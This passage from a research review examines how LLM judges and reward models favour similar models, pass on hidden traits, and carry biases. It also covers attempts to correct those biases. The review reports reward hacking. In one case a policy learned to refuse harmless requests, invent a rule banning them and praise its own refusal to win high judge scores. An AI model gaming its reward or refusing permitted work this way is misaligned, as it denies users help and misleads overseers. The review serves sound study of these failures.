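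Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

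Much of that correlation could arise because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve high marks. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant for all nine judges. The control uses multiple-choice accuracy, which may not match free-text accuracy, so the remaining correlations could still partly reflect real differences in quality.

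These judges were also prompted language models. They decided whether an answer was right from their own knowledge, so they would tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. A reward head learns from preference labels, so it might behave differently. The study is correlational too, since nobody made a model less similar to its judge while holding the model's ability fixed.

Goel and colleagues found that similarity also matters when one model trains another. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 12 pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model gained more when its mistakes differed more from the smaller one's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. On average, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points, finishing 3.3 points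 above the smaller ones. They could apparently combine information from the labels with what they had already learned, which is possible only if the two differ.

Finding a dissimilar judge may get harder as models improve. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons between models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that accurate models still get wrong doesn't seem to explain the trend.

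### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that overrates its own answers would be a poor choice to train a copy of itself. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favour their own news summaries, and that this tendency is related to how well the models recognise the summaries as their own. But a model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, so later studies compare its judgments with an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for instance, subtracts a "gold" judge's scores from the model's.

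Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues added another control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and measured the probability that the judge chose it anyway. They then repeated the test, replacing the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. Only the difference between the two results can come from the judge favouring itself.

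| Judge | Test | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended requests | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Across four reproduced studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance with this control. Most of the apparent favouritism came from the judge's difficulty with questions it couldn't answer well itself.

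That difficulty is still a problem for a policy trained by a copy of itself. On the reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer a third of the time, and training on those choices would reward the error whether the cause was favouritism or ignorance. The control also compares answers only on questions the judge had failed. A policy from another family would fail on partly different questions, some of which the judge could answer, and the test doesn't measure any benefit from the judge catching those errors.

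Evidence is mixed on whether favouritism remains after accounting for quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges initially seemed to favour their own choices, but the effect disappeared after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), however, every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges did, by an amount that didn't track their quality.

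A judge can also favour answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four families, with no model judging its own answers. Yi's answers were the weakest overall, and the Yi judge gave them 49.7% of its votes, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. Compared with the other judges, each of the four favoured its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The result held when the researchers added human verdicts as a control, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items.

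Familiar wording may be part of the cause. On average, judges gave about twice as much probability to the words in their own family's answers as to the words in other families' answers. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this is only an association. A reward head doesn't output word probabilities, but its hidden states come from a network that learned to predict text, so familiar wording may affect its scores too.

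The one comparable result for reward heads comes from Malik and colleagues, who used reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen to rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked responses from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did, even when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data. The test didn't check which responses were right, so it shows a slight preference for related models but doesn't show whether the reward models missed those models' errors.

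### Favouritism that travels through training data

A policy can inherit a judge's habits without sharing its backbone. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 to write answers to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students.

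The preference leakage score measures how much each judge favours the student it taught. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, its average win rate is 50%. Its win rate under its own teacher exceeds that average by 10 points, which is 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students being compared.

| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
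|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both judges score the same students, so differences in the students' quality can't easily explain the high scores. The students had learned something from their teachers' answers, perhaps style or formatting, that the teachers then rewarded. But the effect almost vanished for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so a judge doesn't always favour its own students more than another judge does.

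A reward model and a policy from different families may therefore share habits if one model wrote much of the training text for both.

### When a shared lineage helps

Malik and colleagues also provide the best evidence against simply choosing an unrelated reward model. They trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, always starting from Tülu 3 8B after its supervised fine-tuning. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers from that starting policy. The table shows reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. The last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so their scores can be compared only within a column.

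| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

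The Llama-based reward models were more accurate and chose better answers in best-of-16, but in reinforcement learning they did clearly worse than Tülu-based models trained on the same data. The policy started at 54.1 and gained 2.3 points with the best of these Llama-based models, compared with at least 5.4 points with the Tülu-based model trained on the same preference data.

This does not refute the argument about shared blind spots, because Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and probably share its gaps. The lineages differ only in post-training. The researchers used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, which ruled out other model families.

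They also report the best checkpoint from each run. If a reward model's errors ruin the policy late in training, a score from an earlier checkpoint won't show it. The result is good evidence that a policy can learn more from a related reward model, but it provides little evidence about what happens after a policy has exploited that reward model for a long time.

One possible reason a related reward model helps is the scale of its rewards. Best-of-16 uses only the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size. A reward model that ranks answers well but gives them nearly equal rewards provides a weak signal against the KL penalty. Lowering the penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap, so a small difference in scale can't be the whole reason. Another possibility is that a related reward model stays accurate for longer as the policy changes, because it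 represents the new answers more like those it trained on.

Training data can also make a reward model familiar with the policy's answers. The Tülu preference data included answers from the starting policy, and the Tülu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data did worse in the last two columns.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) gives another example where a model learns better from a teacher in its own family. The paper describes training models to check facts and to decline questions they couldn't answer. Models that learned from another family's worked examples too often answered questions they should have declined. The study suggests that each family represents its uncertainty differently, so examples that fit one family's knowledge don't teach models in another family which questions they can't answer.

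### Traits that pass between models with the same weights

Shared weights can also let a judge influence a policy in ways that are hard to see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called "subliminal learning". They told a teacher model to love cats and had it write only lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists came to favour cats too. They linked the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights.

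Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on the rank of the low-rank adapters and disappears when training changes all the weights. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after. Without the system prompt used during training, the figure after training was only 12.9%.

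Students can pick up a trait from a judge's verdicts as well as from a teacher's text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased judges passed traits to students through labels that only indicated which of two responses was better.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) extended this to reinforcement learning and varied the families of both models. A small Llama or Qwen policy wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the list. A second run used a judge that preferred a different animal, to isolate the effect of the preference.

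The policy moved towards the judge's animal in 18 of 46 valid combinations of model, animals and type of list. No combination met the same standard when the judge came from the other family. None of the 16 combinations with larger judges met it either, even though half of those judges came from the policy's own family. The effect seems to require a judge with the same weights as the policy, or nearly the same, rather than just one from the same developer.

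Judges from the other family showed their preference in their scores, but they gave the extra reward to different lists, and raising the probability of those lists didn't move the policy towards the animal. When the judge was a copy of the policy, it gave extra reward to lists that were linked to the animal in the policy's own weights. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

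The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7%. The animals named in the policy's sampled answers changed in only two combinations. With judges told to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers, transfer appeared in seven of twelve combinations, though in two of those seven the policy moved away from the judge's preference.

The experiment shows that identical weights in the judge and policy can matter during reinforcement learning in a way that the judge's accuracy wouldn't reveal. However, a trait that passes from judge to policy is different from a mistake that both miss, and the reward here came from word probabilities instead of a trained head.

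### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to cross the policy's family with the reward model's family under reinforcement learning and count the errors that remain. The claim that a shared backbone makes a reward model miss the policy's mistakes has therefore not been tested directly. Kim and Choi crossed the families but measured traits rather than errors. Malik and colleagues used reward heads but kept the same pretraining. Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy collapse even with judges from four families, so a shared backbone can't be the only cause of such failures.

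A direct test would train at least two policies with reward models built on each of their base models. Suppose the policies reached these accuracies on problems with checkable answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama policy | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen policy | 70% | 62% |

The matched pairs average 63% and the mixed pairs 68%, so sharing a base model lowers the average by 5 points. Because each policy and each reward model appears once in each average, the comparison doesn't depend on which policy is stronger or which reward model is better overall.

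The reward models would need to be trained on the same preference data, with equal numbers of responses from each policy, so that neither policy's style is more familiar. Each run should continue well past its best point, and researchers should compare policies that have drifted equally far from their starting points. They should also record how often each reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one, since accuracy alone can't distinguish a missed error from a weak training signal. Repeating the run for each pair with several random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

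Adding reward models from a second pretraining run, with the same architecture and text but a different seed, would narrow down the cause. If the reward model with the policy's exact weights missed more of the policy's errors than those from the second run, the problem would lie in those weights. If they all missed the errors equally often, the architecture or the pretraining text would be the more likely source.

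## What reduces inherited blind spots?

Blind spots are easiest to repair when the hidden state already contains the neglected feature and only the head's weights are wrong. A developer can then correct the rewards without retraining the backbone.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models and tried to correct their biases after training. Three were second-generation Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and one was an older model built on Microsoft's DeBERTa. Length, hedging, agreement with the user and the order of the options all affected the rewards in ways they shouldn't have.

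To correct for length, the researchers took maths problems and paired a short correct answer to each with a padded version of it. They subtracted the average final hidden state of the short answers from that of the padded ones and normalized the difference to get a direction p. They then removed a share α (usually 1) of each hidden state's component along p. Researchers use the same edit to test whether a model relies on a property. With a linear head, this amounts to replacing the weights u with u − α(u·p)p, so the correction only reweights what the state contains.

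Suppose a head puts a weight of 2 on length and 1 on correctness. If p is pure length, (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 1), as intended. But if the long examples were also more often correct, p might come out as (0.8, 0.6). The new weights would then be (0.24, −0.32), and the head would score wrong answers higher than correct ones of the same length. This is why both answers used to find p have to be correct.

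The table shows how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one of ordinary length, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
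| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa favoured long answers, while the four newer models penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the bias towards long answers. The correction closed most of the gap in three of the newer models but did little for the Llama-based Skywork model. It pushed DeBERTa slightly below chance, because DeBERTa could barely judge these answers without relying on length.

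The bias against hedging was easier to correct. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction removed nearly all of that penalty. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one almost every time. After the correction, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% of the time on questions it got wrong, so the preference became a useful signal of whether the model could answer the question.

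Results for answer order improved in some models but not in others. Results for stated confidence depended on how much the researchers removed. With α = 1, the correlation between correctness and the confidence label a model preferred rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based one.

### Biases that resist the correction

Removing the direction for agreement with the user reduced useful agreement as well as harmful agreement. On MMLU questions that the Ai2 model could answer, its rate of accepting a user's wrong suggestion fell from 50% to 36%. On questions it couldn't answer, its rate of accepting a correct suggestion fell from 83% to 37%. A single weight on agreement applies whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it affects both cases. Classifiers on the final hidden states were also poor at distinguishing the two kinds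 of agreement.

The researchers consider a preference for the style of particular language models equally resistant, since style is closely tied to content. The evidence for this is weaker, because they report no attempt to correct the rewards for style, and removing one direction left style and length about equally hard to detect.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had more success by penalizing sycophancy. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to give each answer a sycophancy score S and replaced the reward R with R − λS. They chose λ so that, across 32 answers to the same prompt, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward.

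In one test, a chatbot commented on 300 poems after the user claimed to like or dislike each one. Choosing the best of up to 32 comments by the original reward made the chatbot's tone depend more on the user's opinion, while choosing by the corrected reward made it depend less. The better result may be partly because a user's taste is weak evidence of a poem's quality, so the correction had no useful agreement to remove. The test didn't measure whether the comments became more accurate.

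### A corrected reward can still mislead a policy

Removing one bias can push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence both stayed at their original levels. The likely reason is that dropping hedges reduced the length penalty and also raised the reward model's score, since reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

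A benchmark of fixed responses may not reveal whether a correction has removed a bias or only shifted it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction with the same results on a fixed test set can succeed with one starting policy, shift the bias with another and overcorrect with a third. This holds even if the test set includes the true quality of every response. They recommend running best-of-n or a short period of reinforcement learning from at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. They surveyed 30 published projects and found none that reported enough information to show that a bias had been removed cleanly.

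The correction in *One Bias After Another* did fairly well in best-of-64. On chat prompts, it improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models but made them worse for the Ai2 model. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the gain came entirely from DeBERTa.

### Training pairs aimed at one feature

New preference pairs can also change the weights. In the refund example, a developer could write two replies that differ only in the date. Both replies are equally warm, so training on them raises only the weight on correctness.

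In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four reward models to reduce how much they overrate features such as jargon. They took pairs of responses in which neither had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the models to prefer the original chosen response to the altered one. They then tested the models on separate pairs that differed mainly in the feature, comparing the models' choices with the majority verdict of three people.

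| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement rose for lists and sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection, since the reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy less than people did. But with only 100 test pairs per feature, the three smallest changes could be due to chance.

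These pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the feature always appears in the rejected response, so training keeps lowering the feature's weight, even below the right value. Adding pairs in which the better response has the feature would counteract this. Developers can also build pairs from the policy's own checked outputs, as in the caption experiment, and use GRM's text loss to protect other features while they retrain.

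### Reasoning before scoring

Reweighting can't help when a linear head can't read the feature. A reasoning reward model can get around this by writing an assessment before it gives a score. The network reads each word it has written, so later hidden states can build on earlier conclusions. In the tone example, the model might write that the message is chatty but the reply is formal. A linear head may then be able to read the mismatch from the next hidden state.

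*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs, all trained from Qwen3-4B on the same 43,000 examples. The paper's own design, LatentRM, writes an assessment and then applies a linear head to the hidden state just before the written score. Training favours assessments that help the head rank the responses correctly. The table gives each design's rank correlation with the true order.

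| Design | Maths | Science and code | Safety | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.929 | 0.673 |
| Reasoning, then a written score | 0.541 | 0.470 | 0.758 | 0.588 |
| Reasoning, then a head (LatentRM) | 0.685 | 0.712 | 0.850 | 0.712 |

Because the science and code items are pairs, the head's score of 0.600 corresponds to 80% accuracy and LatentRM's 0.712 to 86%. Reasoning followed by a written score did worse than the plain head in every column. The gain came from applying a head to the states that the reasoning produced. However, the plain head did best on safety.

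The comparison with the plain reward model favours LatentRM in two ways. LatentRM uses one copy of the network to write and another to score, so it has about twice as many weights. The researchers also discarded the 40% of examples that were easiest to predict from simple text features, which removed many cases where the plain model would do well.

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose between two responses either immediately or after reasoning. The model averaged 77.6% over three benchmarks when it chose immediately and 84.2% when it reasoned first. It made the immediate choice by outputting a single token rather than through a reward head. Skywork's reward model, which has an ordinary reward head on the same backbone, averaged 83.2% but was trained on more than a thousand times as much preference data. Reasoning therefore seems to make up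 for a great deal of missing data.

However, reasoning makes reward models about a hundred times slower, according to *RLBFF* (2025). It also seems to need a capable model, since *Think Twice* (2025) found that small reasoning reward models could trail even weak models with plain heads.

### Does the reasoning inherit the same errors?

Reasoning comes from the same weights as the hidden states, so it can't supply facts, such as a timetable, that the backbone never learned. It can also follow a mistaken cue. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested prompted judges by telling them that most people preferred the wrong answer. On human-preference data, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell drastically. The model often made its own assessment first, then gradually revised it to match the supposed majority. Reasoning models resisted the cue better on factual questions.

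*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes reward models that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict raised the agreement between the models' reasons and people's from 25% to 37%.

Training policies with these judges is the most revealing test of them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026, not the Skywork team) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. The fine-tuned judges had no reward head and wrote their scores as text. Policies trained with judges that scored immediately soon learned to exploit them, and gpt-oss-120b gave those policies lower scores as training continued. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies kept improving according to both the judge they trained with and gpt-oss-120b.

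These gains also came from reward hacking. A Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that banned them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The stronger judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of another benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5.

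The reasoning judges had learned by copying the stronger judge's written reasoning, and this mattered more than reasoning itself. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, policies exploited them just as they had exploited the other judges. The judges that copied the reasoning apparently inherited the stronger judge's weakness as well as its skill.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), however, judges that answered immediately usually produced better policies than judges that reasoned, even though the reasoning judges did better on fixed tests. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points (a rating based on head-to-head comparisons) between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. This may be partly because the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, which also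 failed on its own in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

### Information from outside the model

Information that the backbone lacks has to come from somewhere else. Adding reward models with different pretraining, or choosing a judge from another family, helps only if the new model captures information that the old one lacks. A tool could look up the last bus in the timetable. A program could run both versions of the largest-prime-factor function on 15. The correct version returns 5 and the faulty one returns 1, so the test distinguishes them even though their hidden states may be almost identical.

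Even a little outside information can help, as it did when Rentschler and Roberts gave a judge the true answers to 1% of the training problems.

Liu and colleagues tested another kind of help, a marking guide for each request. gpt-oss-120b wrote the guides, and Qwen3-14B used them to score answers without reasoning. The guides raised Qwen's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fine-tuning alone raised agreement to 87.8, and adding the guides brought it to 89.7. But gpt-oss-120b had also produced the reference scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to match that model's preferences. Policies still exploited the fine-tuned judge that used the guides.

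Any outside check can also have gaps. If a program tests a function only on the input 15, for which the correct output is 5, a policy can earn full marks by always returning 5. People can catch such tricks, but human review is expensive. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid a dollar per verdict and collected three verdicts per pair. At that rate, labelling Skywork's 26 million pairs would cost $78 million.

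### How to tell which kind of blind spot it is

A developer can narrow down the cause with minimal pairs, which are responses that differ only in the neglected feature. For refund dates, each prompt could give the purchase date and the shop's rules, and the two replies could be identical except that one states the wrong deadline. The wrong date should be too early as often as too late, so that no model can succeed by always choosing the later one. The developer then trains three models on the same pairs and tests them on new ones:

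- **A probe** on the frozen backbone, which may be nonlinear and may read any layer or token. It tests whether the information is there at all.
- **A retrained head**, which is linear and reads only the last token's final hidden state. It tests whether the existing design can use the information.
- **A fully trained model**, in which the backbone changes too. It tests whether training can make the information usable.

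Suppose the original reward model is right on 52% of 500 test pairs. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Probe | Retrained head | Fully trained model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 91% | Wrong weight in the head |
| 88% | 54% | 86% | Present, but the head can't read it |
| 51% | 50% | 52% | Probably not encoded |
| 52% | 51% | 85% | Unclear |

Suppose the refund pairs give the second row. With 500 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 46% and 54%, so the retrained head may have learned nothing. But the probe's 88% shows that the backbone contains information about the right deadline. Training the same head on more pairs would be a waste. The developer could instead try a nonlinear head, read an earlier layer, train the backbone, or let the model work out the deadline in writing before it scores.

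If the results matched the first row, the developer could keep the backbone and retrain the head on a mix of the new pairs and ordinary ones. If they matched the third row, the best option would be to have a program calculate the deadline and add it to the judge's prompt. But before relying on a failed probe, the developer should check that a probe succeeds on the same pairs with a different backbone.

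The fourth row could mean that full training built a new feature, that the probe missed an existing one, or that the trained model learned a shortcut. Testing the trained model on pairs with different wording and different shop rules would help rule out a shortcut. No individual fact, such as a bus time, should appear in both the training and test pairs, or the fully trained model could pass the test by memorising the timetable.
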